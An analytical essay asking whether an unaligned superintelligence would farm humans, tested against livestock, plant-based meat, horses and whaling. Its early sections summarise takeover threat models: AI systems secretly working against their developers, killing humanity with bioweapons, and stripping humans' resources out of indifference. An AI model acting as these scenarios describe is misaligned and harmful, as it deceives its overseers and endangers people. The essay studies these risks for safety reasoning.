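# Would a superintelligence farm humans? Cheaper machine substitutes and the livestock precedent

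## The argument that a superintelligence would have no use for human livestock

Factory farming is the raising of animals in large numbers, usually indoors, at the lowest cost a producer can manage. Farmers keep billions of chickens, pigs and other animals this way, and writers on artificial intelligence often cite the practice when they ask what a far more capable machine might do with people. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would have at least as large an advantage over humans as humans have over chickens. If its goals also did not include human welfare, making it unaligned, it might breed, confine and kill people according to what they yield, as farmers do with livestock. Some people fear this more than extinction, because farmed humans could go on suffering for as long as farming them was worthwhile.

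Farm animals can suffer without anyone wanting them to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point about eggs in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Egg company executives cared mainly about the number of eggs, and very unpleasant conditions turned out to be the cheapest way to get more. Breeders of meat chickens wanted more meat sooner, and some modern birds now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, makes the same point about pigs, which people cage because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. He concludes that the danger from AI lies in indifference and has little to do with malevolence.

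A common reply is that people farm animals because they lack a cheaper way to get eggs, meat and milk, whereas a superintelligence would have cheaper ways to get what it wanted. It could build machines that beat humans at almost any task, so it would have no more reason to keep humans than a haulage firm with lorries has to keep horses. Part of this reply is strong, but it is much less reassuring than it first seems.

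### Killed, kept for use, or cared for

An unaligned superintelligence might kill humans, on purpose or as a side effect. It might keep them for use. Or it might keep them because it cares about them, but that would require at least a weak goal about people, which would make the AI slightly less unaligned than the definition allows. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists such outcomes, from the killing of all or most humans to a "zookeeper" future in which the AI keeps some people alive and, to an extent, looks after them. It also says that keeping humans happy would probably take almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources. That may well be true, but the AI would still have to want humans to be happy, at least a little.

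Instrumental preservation means keeping humans alive because they serve some other goal, and it need not involve farming them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a misaligned and acquisitive AI that behaves like a sensible autocrat. It takes only some of what humans make, because a ruler who takes everything drives people away and reduces his future income. Subjects of such a ruler might live tolerably. Treating humans like livestock would be harsher, because the AI would breed, confine and kill them based on yield alone. Both arrangements depend on humans producing something that the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

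In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which humans stop being useful and then die, all within about two years. They published it in April 2025 as a best guess at one of many possible futures, with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI called Agent-4 after its own researchers find signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

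By 2028 Agent-5 is running new industrial zones. Many displaced workers take very well-paid jobs there, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 a joint American and Chinese system, Consensus-1, takes over, with distorted goals inherited from both of its predecessors. A few niche industries still sell goods to the robot economy. Everybody else has a job that is only for show or lives on a luxurious basic income. In 2030 Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, finds the people too much of an impediment, and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or possible revival.

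At the end of the story, bioengineered human-like creatures on the rebuilt Earth sit in office-like rooms, read reports of what the AIs are doing and excitedly approve of all of it, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that these creatures are to humans "what corgis are to wolves".

AI 2027 is a scenario, not evidence that events will go this way, and according to a later clarification, 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, with its median estimates somewhat later. It still illustrates how people's treatment can depend on their usefulness. While robots are scarce, the workers of 2028 earn high wages and are not treated as livestock. Once robots are plentiful, the same people are an obstacle. The closest thing to a farm comes at the very end, when the AI breeds human-like creatures, not humans, to supply something it wants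 that only such creatures can provide.

### The numbered argument

Stated with its premises apart, the reply runs:

1. Farmers keep livestock because nothing cheaper supplies what buyers want.
2. A superintelligence could make something that serves almost any purpose better than a human does.
3. An AI indifferent to humans keeps them only where they are the best use of the resources they take.
4. So such an AI would not farm humans.

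The conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is needed to stop factory farming from counting as a counterexample. If people keep animals for other reasons, such as habit or a desire for meat from a real cow even when substitutes are available, then a powerful agent can go on farming after a cheaper product arrives, and factory farming is again some evidence against the conclusion. The "almost" in premise 2 also limits the conclusion. The premises show that an indifferent AI would not farm humans, except possibly for the purposes that "almost" leaves out.

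Premise 2 is very old. In Book I of *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle calls the slave a living possession and the servant a kind of instrument. He then imagines lifeless instruments that work unaided, like the statues of Daedalus and the self-moving tripods of Hephaestus in Greek legend. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre by themselves, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." In the next chapter he remarks that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both serve the needs of life with their bodies. Book I therefore contains both the comparison with livestock and the idea that machines could make slaves unnecessary, though Aristotle does not discuss what would then happen to the slaves.

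Yudkowsky and Soares give the modern version in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the same site. They write that a human and a chess program playing as a team beat a human alone but lose to the program alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. Some people answer that human advice would still add variety, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also need less energy to run.

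Chess and diagnosis are narrow fields, and outperforming humans in them is far from outperforming humans at nearly everything. The argument relies largely on the definition of superintelligence to cover the difference, since an AI that did not outperform humans at nearly everything would not qualify. But the definition covers only ability. A machine can be better than a person at a job and still cost more than it is worth, so the argument also needs premise 3, which is about cost.

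Take a human whom the AI might keep for a year. Let V(human) be what that person would contribute to the AI's goals in the year, and R(human) the upkeep: the energy, land, matter and supervision needed to keep the person alive and usable. Let V(alternative) and R(alternative) be the same quantities for the best other thing the AI could do with those resources. Premise 3 then says that an indifferent AI keeps the human only if

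**V(human) / R(human) ≥ V(alternative) / R(alternative)**

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose a worker contributes 10 units of value and uses 100 units of resources, a ratio of 0.1. A robot that does the same work with 20 units of resources has a ratio of 0.5, so it is the better use of resources. Even if no robot could do the job, the AI might be able to cover the worker's share of farmland with solar panels and get 30 units of value from the same 100 units of resources. That ratio is 0.3, still higher than the worker's. A human therefore has to beat both the machine that would do the same job and every unrelated use of the same land and power. Cows face less competition from other uses of land, because people who own pasture in wet hills often have little else to do with it.

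The right-hand side of the inequality should be the value of the next unit of resources, which may be well below the average. An AI might gain almost nothing from its billionth data centre, even if the first thousand mattered a great deal. If the AI had more energy and matter than it could use, the right-hand side would fall towards zero and even a fairly useless human could satisfy the inequality. The inequality also leaves out the resources needed to remove people. An AI might leave humans where they are because removing them would use resources worth more than the land, in which case it would neither keep them nor kill them. Whether that is likely depends on how strongly such an agent would seek more resources.

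### Would an indifferent AI leave humans alone?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) addresses this with a mathematical model. The model's universe is divided into regions, each in some state. An agent assigns a value to each region's state and chooses the sequence of actions that gives the highest final total. Actions can consume and produce resources, and the agent can move resources between regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. In the intended interpretation, humans live in such a region.

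Let u be the highest total value the agent can reach outside the human region using only the resources already there. Suppose the agent can extract resources from the human region in a way that recovers the resources spent on it, as a solar panel recovers the energy used to make it, and suppose those resources would let the agent do better than u. Then every optimal plan extracts something from the human region. This can hold even if the agent cares a little about what happens there. If the best and worst states of the human region differ in value to the agent by at most Δ, every optimal plan still extracts resources whenever doing so raises the total elsewhere above u + Δ. The hopeful remark that human happiness would take few resources to provide therefore needs a condition, because a weak concern for people protects them only if the AI would gain even less by overriding it.

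The theorems don't show that the agent would take nearly everything, because a plan that takes one lorryload of gravel also counts as extraction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares support that stronger claim with a toy example in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent wants 1s. It can destroy a bit by burning it for a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. If there are enough 0s elsewhere that it wants to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. In a region it values, it sets bits to 1 and burns the rest. Neither policy depends on what an inhabitant of the region might have wanted.

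Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an AI with access to greater resources elsewhere, such as in the asteroid belt, would have reason to strip the Earth if it gained more resources than it used. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the biomass on an average square metre stores about a hundred million more. Humans using quite modest tools already get more energy from the land than they spend extracting it. The agent in their analysis cooperates with humans only as long as it gains more from trade than from taking what they have.

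The model describes an idealised maximiser that can in effect foresee the results of its actions and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it cannot establish when a real, limited system would start to behave this way. More importantly for the livestock question, the model does not establish whether a powerful indifferent agent would clear the region where humans live or farm it. It gives strong grounds for expecting such an agent to interfere there, but a human farm is also a way of drawing resources from the region. The agent would choose whichever option yields more, so the argument still depends on premise 2.

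### The AI that values symmetry

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would end up loving humans, because humans are so good at simplifying. People make similar arguments about AIs that value art or truth. Because those words make any conclusion sound pleasant, Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry instead. They ask whether an AI that valued symmetry would look after people because human bodies are symmetrical and people manufacture many car wheels.

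A superintelligence that wanted symmetrical objects would not keep humans to make them, because it could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical and turn the material of human civilisation into factories that make such objects faster than people do. Proponents of this argument compare the idea that it would keep humans with the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods as a source of heat and electricity, even though there are more efficient sources of both. Eden also dismisses the film's human power station, because a body generates no more electricity than a potato and costs far more to farm. The potato comparison should perhaps not be taken literally, but the objection is sound, because a body gives off only the energy it took in as food, and the machines could have burned the food.

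Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the optimist's sake, that the AI's idea of symmetry is so peculiar that only humans satisfy it. Even then, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person repeatedly or engineer a more symmetrical kind. Letting people walk about is also not the most efficient way to store them, and "probably they wind up in farms." Being indispensable has kept chickens in existence without protecting individual birds. Farmers still keep them because nobody has found a better way to make an egg, but they house them as cheaply as possible and have replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers.

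Cloning and controlled breeding also weaken one objection to the idea that humans could be kept as livestock permanently. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an evolutionary psychologist, questions whether anyone could hold a reproducing species in one condition for ever, since it would keep evolving and might become better at resisting. That doubt is reasonable for human tyrants, but an owner who decides which animals breed also controls how they evolve. Cattle farmers, for example, have generally preferred docile animals.

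The second half of the example can be challenged because it assumes a preference strict enough to rule out wheels but loose enough to allow engineered humans in storage. An AI might conceivably value humans as some people value wild wolves, unmanaged and as they are, and a farm would then spoil what it valued. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably call that one more lucky coincidence on top of several others, and it is hard to see why training would produce that exact preference. Still, the forecast of farms holds only if the AI's preferences allow humans to be redesigned.

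The two halves of the example involve different kinds of use for people. A functional use is defined by its result, so anything that produces the result will do. Pulling a plough, generating electricity and making symmetrical objects are all functional uses. A use tied to humans is defined partly by reference to humans, so only something the user counts as human will do. Studying how humans behave is one such use, and so is getting approval from humans, if the AI wants their approval in particular. Premise 2 is strong for functional uses, and a substitute (anything that gives the user what the human gave it) takes over as soon as it is cheap enough. For uses tied to humans, getting better at building machines helps only as far as the AI will accept a machine, or a corgi-like descendant, as human.

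Livestock-like treatment is therefore a risk mainly where machines cannot replace humans. This can be permanent, when the use specifically requires humans, or temporary, when the machines are not yet ready, as in the industrial zones of *AI 2027*. Whether the substitutes would themselves suffer is a separate question. Ben West argued in 2017 that the most efficient methods will tend not to involve suffering.

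### Why the same premises predict extinction

If humans fail the test in premise 3, an indifferent AI has a better use for everything that keeps them alive, and it diverts the farmland and power they need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which nearly everyone dies, includes one in which this happens without any plan to kill humanity. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies dwindle, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises. Machines kill some violent protesters as pests, but most of the remaining humans die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

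Eden notes that hunters wiped out the sea mink, though no one had set out to exterminate it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if people learned to make beef directly, there would be many fewer cows, and they don't expect the surplus cows to live out their lives in pleasant meadows. Aristotle thought tame animals were better off under human rule because "then they are preserved", but that holds only as long as somebody needs them.

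An AI that has no use for humans thus has less reason to keep them in bad conditions, but also less reason to keep them at all. The third fate, in which the AI places some value on humans themselves, could save people under these premises, but the argument from cheap substitutes gives no reason to expect it.

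## Why animals are still farmed although plant protein is cheaper

Protein from plants usually costs less than protein from meat. So if what buyers want is protein, the reply from cheap substitutes is wrong to assume that farmers keep livestock because nothing cheaper supplies it. Dried lentils are about a quarter protein by weight, slightly more than raw chicken breast and clearly more than fatty minced beef, and a kilo of lentils usually costs much less than a kilo of either. Soybeans contain even more protein. *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives* (Jahn, Guhl and Erhard, 2024) also reports that a gram of protein costs less from plants than from meat. People have long eaten plant proteins such as tofu, yet farmers still slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens.

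The premise could still be true of meat, as opposed to protein. Plant-based products that imitate meat generally cost more than meat. In the United States, alternatives to beef cost about 20% more than beef in 2023, according to Jahn and colleagues. *Plant-based meat alternatives*, a working note that Reinstein wrote with the help of AI and that has not been peer-reviewed, gives a gap of 8% for 2025, though the average for real beef includes steaks, which have few plant-based counterparts. In Germany, the imitations cost 45% more than meat in 2024. Beans are cheap, and part of the expense seems to come from turning them into something like beef.

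If price were the only obstacle, premise 1 would hold for meat, and the farms would close once the factories became efficient enough. But the farms might stay open, depending on what else people want from meat.

### What people pay for when they buy meat

A meat-eater may be paying for nutrition, taste and texture, a familiar dinner, the impression it makes on guests, or the fact that it came from an animal. Nutrition is a functional use, and so is taste, because any food that causes the same sensations will do. Habit is mostly functional too, since somebody who always has sausages on Fridays could keep eating them without noticing a change in the recipe. Status is less clear, because a steak impresses guests only if they believe it is steak. A buyer who cares that the food came from an animal has a use tied to animals, which no plant product can meet.

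In blind tastings, meat-eaters have rated animal products higher on average than plant-based ones. *Open-Source Benchmarking of Plant-Based and Animal Meats* (van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) analyses blind tastings by 2,684 meat-eating Americans in restaurants in San Francisco and New York. The tastings covered 121 plant-based products in 14 categories and a best-selling animal product in each category. On a seven-point scale, the animal products averaged 5.7, the best plant-based product in each category averaged 5.0, and plant-based products as a whole averaged 4.3. Bacon and steak had the least convincing imitations. For unbreaded chicken fillets, 40% of tasters preferred real chicken, 32% preferred the best imitation and 28% liked both equally, a difference that could be due to chance.

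Taste explains some of the demand for animals, and plant-based products sell better where they taste closer to meat. Van den Bedem and colleagues put their share of sales at about 14% in burgers and mince but under 1% in bacon and hot dogs. Reinstein gives 6 to 7% for burger patties alone, so the share depends on what is counted. But even 14% is far below the 47% of tasters who rated plant-based burgers as good as the beef one or better. Price and shelf space account for some of that difference, so a desire for meat from real cows can't explain all of it.

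Knowing what is in the food also changes how people judge it. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), a review by the researcher Jacob Peacock, describes several experiments on this. In one, 175 Americans tasted four burgers, and only some of the tasters were told what each burger was. The informed tasters ranked the pea-protein Beyond Burger last instead of third, but they still ranked the plant-based Impossible Burger first, ahead of beef. In another, 102 French people compared a meat sausage with a plant-based one on a scale from −10, for a strong preference for meat, to 10. Seeing the packaging weakened their average preference for meat from −6.2 to −4.3. Learning that a product is plant-based doesn't always make people like it less, so the evidence that people value animal origin for its own sake is weaker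 than one might expect.

### Equal taste, equal price and half price

Peacock concludes that matching meat on price, taste and convenience would probably not be enough to make most present-day consumers switch to plant-based meat, although many of its advocates have expected it to be. Supporters of that idea cite surveys in which Americans rate what matters to them when they buy food. Peacock points out that taste ranks first in these surveys, but none of them puts price, taste and convenience in the top three places, and they ask about only a few factors. When one survey added trust in the brand in 2019, that factor ranked second.

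Hypothetical choice experiments are more direct, since participants pick from an imaginary menu with stated prices. In a Canadian one, the researcher told participants that all the burgers tasted the same. At equal prices, 70% chose beef, 25% chose the plant-based burger and 5% chose neither. In an American one, about 19% chose a plant-based or lab-grown burger, and 27% did so after reading how these burgers were made and how closely the plant-based one imitated meat. In a similar Swedish study, only 11% of hamburger eaters chose the plant-based option. A survey of 27,000 meat-eaters in 27 countries produced a much higher figure, with 41% overall and 45% of the Swedes preferring plant-based meat if taste, nutrition and cost were equal. The survey had asked about the environment first and did not let people choose neither, which probably raised the figure, but the fourfold difference between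 the two Swedish results suggests that wording matters a lot.

In the Canadian experiment, only 8% of participants said they believed that the burgers would all taste the same, so many of those who chose beef may have done so because they expected it to taste better. This is realistic, because shoppers are also sceptical, but the experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people would insist on beef if they were sure that the imitation was perfect.

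Plant-based meat has reached similar shares of actual restaurant sales. Plant-based hot dogs made up about 8% of Ikea's hot dog sales in 2019 and cost no more than the meat ones. The Impossible Burger reached about 15% of burger sales at a sample of Burger King branches, where it usually cost slightly more, and sales of beef burgers did not fall. Some of the early interest was curiosity. In one group of branches, Impossible Burger sales dropped from 30 a day to 20 in the weeks after the launch.

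A field trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, came closer to measuring whether plant-based meat replaces beef. Almost all students there pay for dining halls by the term, so a plant-based burrito costs them no more than a steak one, and the staff prepare both. In the ten weeks after one hall introduced Impossible's plant-based mince, 26% of students at its burrito counter chose the Impossible burrito, 7% the vegetable one and 67% the steak. The vegetable burrito's share had been 15% before, so the Impossible burrito replaced some vegetable burritos as well as steak ones.

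Across the whole hall, Impossible mince went into 11.4% of main courses, but the share containing beef fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Measured against two other halls that did not serve Impossible mince, the fall was 3.2 points. Even that may overstate the effect, because students could walk to whichever hall had the food they liked. When Peacock pooled all three halls to allow for this, the fall in beef was 0.3 points.

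The trial was an imperfect comparison because it tested plant-based mince against cubed and shredded steak and did not assign the halls at random. But the university advertised the new dish, taught students about the environmental effects of food and put carbon labels on the menus, which should have encouraged students to choose it. Peacock's later peer-reviewed version of the review, published in *Appetite* and dated January 2026, adds newer studies of prices and reaches the same overall conclusion.

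Premise 1 is about cheaper substitutes, so a comparison at equal prices doesn't fully test it. Jahn and colleagues asked 1,123 Americans to choose lunch from a menu with a beef burger, a plant-based imitation, a veggie burger and a falafel burger. The normal price was $10, but most participants saw one burger priced 25% higher or lower. The researchers used the answers to build a statistical model, which predicts that 73.9% of people would choose beef and 21.3% a plant-based burger at equal prices. If the plant-based burgers were half price, 57% would still choose beef and 37.8% a plant-based burger.

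The half-price figures should carry less weight than the others. They are extrapolated from the model, because nobody in the experiment saw a plant-based burger for less than $7.50. Participants also didn't have to pay for or eat anything, and the plant-based burger had a flattering picture, an AI-generated image of a beef burger. Real sales give even less reason to expect many people to switch to cheaper products. Peacock found two studies of American grocery data that disagreed about whether cheaper plant-based meat reduces or increases beef sales, and both effects were tiny.

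Most people nonetheless seem to find plant-based food acceptable. In a separate survey of 1,003 Americans, Jahn and colleagues estimated that 68.9% would choose one of the plant-based burgers if the menu had no beef. Biesbroek, Klockenbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for Meat and Meat Alternatives in Different Meal Scenarios*, asked 272 Dutch people who had recently eaten meat, meat replacers and legumes to pick ingredients for imaginary dinners. With everything else equal, they preferred meat to replacers and replacers to legumes. For a pasta dish, dividing the estimated preferences by the estimated effect of price makes meat worth about €1.10 more than a replacer and €1.90 more than legumes. Replacing a red health label with a green one affected choices more than either difference. About 30% of the participants were much less willing to pay for the alternatives, but a typical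 participant would give up meat if the alternatives were discounted enough.

Such discounts are rare in shops. *The meatball matchup* reports that plant-based products made up 1.7% of American packaged meat and seafood sales in 2024, and Reinstein gives 1.4% for 2025. Of the households that bought any in 2025, 96% also bought meat. Reinstein suggests that matching the taste of meat may be necessary but not sufficient to replace it, which is probably all that many of the advocates originally believed.

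### Meat without the animal

Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in steel tanks, would be a better test of whether people want the animal itself. It is animal tissue, so it might satisfy people who insist on real meat but don't mind whether it was ever part of a living animal. So far, cost has been an obstacle. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated that a large factory could make it for about $37 a kilogram using the cheaper of two processes he analysed, excluding the cost of turning the cells into food and the shop's margin.

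Some governments have also banned cultivated meat. Singapore allowed a company to sell cultivated chicken in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, and Texas began a two-year ban in September 2025. A ban lets farmers keep selling farmed meat whatever eaters prefer and however cheap the substitute becomes. The comparison with AI fails here because a superintelligence that had taken over would not face a lobby trying to protect the farming of humans.

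### Would farming survive better technology?

Many people who think about the very long term expect cheaper processes to replace factory farming over the centuries because factory farming wastes energy. An animal burns much of its feed keeping warm and moving about, so turning the same crops directly into food should need less land and power.

Some advocates for farmed animals think this is far too confident. They point out that beef, the usual example, is especially wasteful. A chicken needs only 1.7 to 2 kilos of feed for each kilo it gains, and some fish and insects need less than one, which is possible because feed is mostly dry and animals are mostly water. Animal farming is also improving, as are its competitors. Meat chickens grow about twice as fast as they did in the 1950s, and farmers now use sensors and machine learning to detect disease and pack animals more tightly. Plant foods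 are still generally more efficient, but the gap is narrower than the comparison with beef suggests and it keeps changing, so it is a weaker guide to the next thousand years.

People also farm animals for things other than food. They raise fish as ornaments and silkworms for cloth, and researchers hope to grow human organs inside pigs, which could give farmers a new reason to keep pigs even if nobody ate pork. Moving into space might not end animal farming either. The physicist Gerard O'Neill's 1974 plan for space colonies relied on poultry and pork for much of the settlers' protein, and some more recent proposals for feeding people on Mars include insect farms.

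The case for taking this seriously depends as much on the number of animals involved as on likelihood. Farmers kill about 23 vertebrates a year, including fish, for each person alive, or roughly 1,600 over a lifetime. Suppose that another hundred trillion people live on Earth and that the average rate falls to 15% of today's. Farmers would then kill about 24 thousand trillion more vertebrates. The 15% is a guess, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about 24 trillion more killed.

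The best reply is that most people in the far future may be digital minds without bodies, who would have little use for pork. That seems right to me about food, but it is an argument about what people want rather than about energy, so anyone who makes it has to concede that efficiency alone does not settle whether farming ends.

### The premise restated

Premise 1 survives in a weaker form:

Farmers keep livestock where enough buyers prefer the animal product to every substitute at current prices. Some of those buyers may care where a product came from as well as what it does for them.

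A defender of the original wording could reply that a plant-based burger, however cheap or tasty, is no substitute for a buyer who wants meat from a real cow, so that buyer still has no cheaper substitute. This reading makes premise 1 true whatever buyers prefer. But premise 1 then gives no reason to think that better technology ends farming, so the argument depends on premise 2.

An AI with preferences as particular as those of meat-eaters might therefore keep humans even if it had better machines for every job. But it would probably switch to a substitute more readily than meat-eaters do. Much of the attachment to meat seems to come from habit and from doubt about the imitation, and a superintelligence could check for itself whether an imitation gave it what it wanted. Price would also give it a stronger reason to switch, since plant-based meat costs roughly as much as meat or somewhat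 more, whereas a machine might need a thousandth of a human's upkeep. A preference worth a euro or two per dinner would not outweigh a saving that large.

Wealth, however, can sustain farming despite cheaper substitutes, because rich buyers can afford to indulge minor tastes. Silk is an inefficient way to make cloth, and cheap synthetic fibres are widely available, yet China produced 86,500 tonnes of silk in 2018. At no more than 5 grams of silk per silkworm, that meant killing at least 17 billion silkworms. If an AI had even a slight taste that only humans could satisfy, and resources to spare on that scale, it might keep a great many humans.

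## What cheaper substitutes did to horses, whaling, animal testing and slavery

Farmed meat is an incomplete test of the argument because nobody yet sells a cheap substitute that most people find as good. Tractors and kerosene, by contrast, were clearly better than what they replaced. But of the four cases below, only the horse fits the argument closely, and even the use of horses did not quite end.

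### Horses

Americans kept about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%, according to figures in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). The peak total included several million mules, and Farmer Mac's *“Pasture” Prime?* (2025) puts the peak for horses alone at about 20 million. The later counts missed many riding horses because the Department of Agriculture counted only animals on farms, but Kilby still places the low point in the 1950s.

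Tractors were faster and cheaper than horses and mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a wartime study from the American South in which replacing mules with tractors cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half. Farmers first stopped using horses to pull the heaviest machines and kept them longer for light work such as planting. In 1956 about a third of farms still used horses or mules on at least one day, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten. The animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, which had too little land to justify buying a tractor.

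Many of the displaced animals became pet food. Csorba's annual figures add up to about 2.7 million horses and mules slaughtered for animal food at federally inspected plants between 1948 and 1958, roughly 40% of the number that left farms.

Horse numbers later recovered. The American Horse Council, a lobbying group, estimated 9.2 million in 2003, and its *2023 Economic Impact Study* gives 6.65 million. Veterinary33, using a slightly higher total, classes only 8% as working horses, with 43% recreational, 17% show horses, and 17% racehorses or their breeding stock.

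Yudkowsky and Soares treat the horse as a warning in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* They write that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that if the human population fell as much as the horse population did, it would be the worst event in history. They add that horses would have declined further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. Nick Bostrom made a similar point earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that horses kept a few practical advantages, such as in police work, but that most survive because people enjoy riding and racing them. He added that a cheap machine with the shape, feel, smell and behaviour of a horse would probably reduce demand further.

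People can like horses because they care about them, as someone who feeds a retired pony for twenty years does, or because they want to do things with them, such as racing. Machines can't replace racehorses, because the races are for horses. Wanting to do things with horses seems to involve far more money than caring about them. The American Horse Council attributes $36.4 billion of economic activity to racing and $325 million to rescues and sanctuaries, although many owners also keep old horses at home. Breeding also follows the market. Americans registered about 2,000 thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s, more than 50,000 by the late 1980s and an estimated 17,300 in 2022, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

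Wild horses are closer to animals that people keep for their own sake. A 1971 American law protects herds on federal land, even though hardly anyone uses them. Kilby reports that about 32,000 horses and donkeys were living on the range in March 2006, some 4,000 more than the government wanted, with another 26,000 in holding facilities. The government used culling and birth control to limit the herds. To save the cost of feeding unadopted animals for life, Congress also allowed it in December 2004 to sell them, with no conditions on what the buyer did with them. The protection depended on how much the public was willing to spend.

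Bostrom also points out that humans, unlike horses, own capital, so they could still have an income if nobody wanted their labour. For a long time, about 30% of the world's income has gone to the owners of capital and the rest to workers. If machines could do all the work, competition would push wages below what a person needs to live on, but nearly all income would go to capital, and total income would be vastly larger. People with even modest savings could become rich.

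This is a good reason to doubt that unemployment alone would do to people what it did to horses, at least if they own something. But it holds only if somebody enforces property rights. Bostrom raises the point while discussing a world with many competing AIs, where property law might survive. An unaligned superintelligence that had taken over would have no need to honour people's property rights.

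### Whaling

In 1861, two years after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania, *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of sperm whales in evening dress celebrating the discovery. Kerosene was replacing whale oil in lamps, and people still credit it with saving the whales. The sociologist Richard York disputes this in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017), because most of the killing came afterwards. According to an article about York's paper on the website Resilience, crews in sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899, and industrial whalers killed as many again between 1900 and 1962 and as many again in the next ten years. Researchers estimate that whalers killed 2.9 million whales of all species in the twentieth century, as Scientific American reported. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Modern Whaling*, put the nineteenth-century total at more than 350,000.

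Kerosene displaced whale oil in lighting. McCollough and Check (2010) argue that without petroleum, growing demand would have kept American whalers chasing a shrinking population. Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, note that the sperm whale catch had already been falling for two decades when kerosene lamps arrived, as coal gas, lard oil and vegetable oils took over parts of the market. But American whalers who hunted right whales and bowheads stayed in business for decades more by selling baleen, the flexible plates from the whales' mouths, which manufacturers used to stiffen corsets.

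Norwegian whalers meanwhile built a new industry by selling rather poor oil in a declining market. Davis and colleagues attribute this to very low costs. Labour was cheap, and fast species such as blue and fin whales were plentiful off Norway's northern coast, though men in rowing boats could hardly ever catch them. In the 1860s Svend Foyn fitted a small steamship with a cannon that fired explosive harpoons and a winch strong enough to stop a dead whale from sinking. A crew of six to twelve could now hunt these species. Kerosene had lowered the price of lamp oil, but the cost of killing a whale fell as well.

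Whale oil gained new uses early in the twentieth century, when chemists found that hydrogenation, which turns liquid oils into solid fats, could make it odourless and suitable for soap and margarine. After a further improvement in 1929, manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. Whale oil made up 37% of British margarine between 1932 and 1936, according to the article about York. In 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern began work, allowing crews to process whales in the open sea. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales that year to 40,201 in 1931.

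Petroleum replaced part of what whalers sold, but it also helped them hunt. The first steam catchers burned coal, but later ones had diesel engines. York argues that factory fleets could not have existed without fossil fuels to drive the ships, run the freezers and process the oil before it went rancid. By 1938 a single factory ship could take more whales in a season than the American fleet of 1846, which had more than 700 vessels.

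Whaling peaked in the 1960s at about 80,000 animals a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s*. Some of this killing met no demand. Soviet fleets had targets in five-year plans, and one scientist concluded that they killed humpbacks "for little reason other than to say they had killed them."

York thinks bans and restrictions were needed to save the whales. Messinger and Trembath reply that substitutes came first and made effective bans politically possible. At an industry meeting in 1971, a year before the United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act, two lubricant specialists reported that replacements for sperm oil were as good and no more expensive. Others at the meeting thought few replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities.

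Messinger and Trembath's order of events fits American sperm oil, but it fits blue whales less well. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, gave blue whales complete protection in 1965 because their number had fallen from about 340,000 to 5,000. Scarcity, better substitutes and the commission's ban on commercial whaling from 1986 all helped end most whaling. Kerosene had ended one use of whales more than a century earlier.

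### Animal testing

Pregnancy testing is a small example of complete replacement. From the late 1920s, doctors tested for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into a mouse or rabbit and examining the animal's ovaries. Later, many used African clawed frogs, which laid eggs within hours if the woman was pregnant. In the 1960s, tests that used antibodies to detect the pregnancy hormone directly made the animals unnecessary, because doctors had used them only to show that the hormone was present. But biologists already had colonies of the frogs, which lay large eggs all year round, and the frogs became a standard animal for studying how embryos develop.

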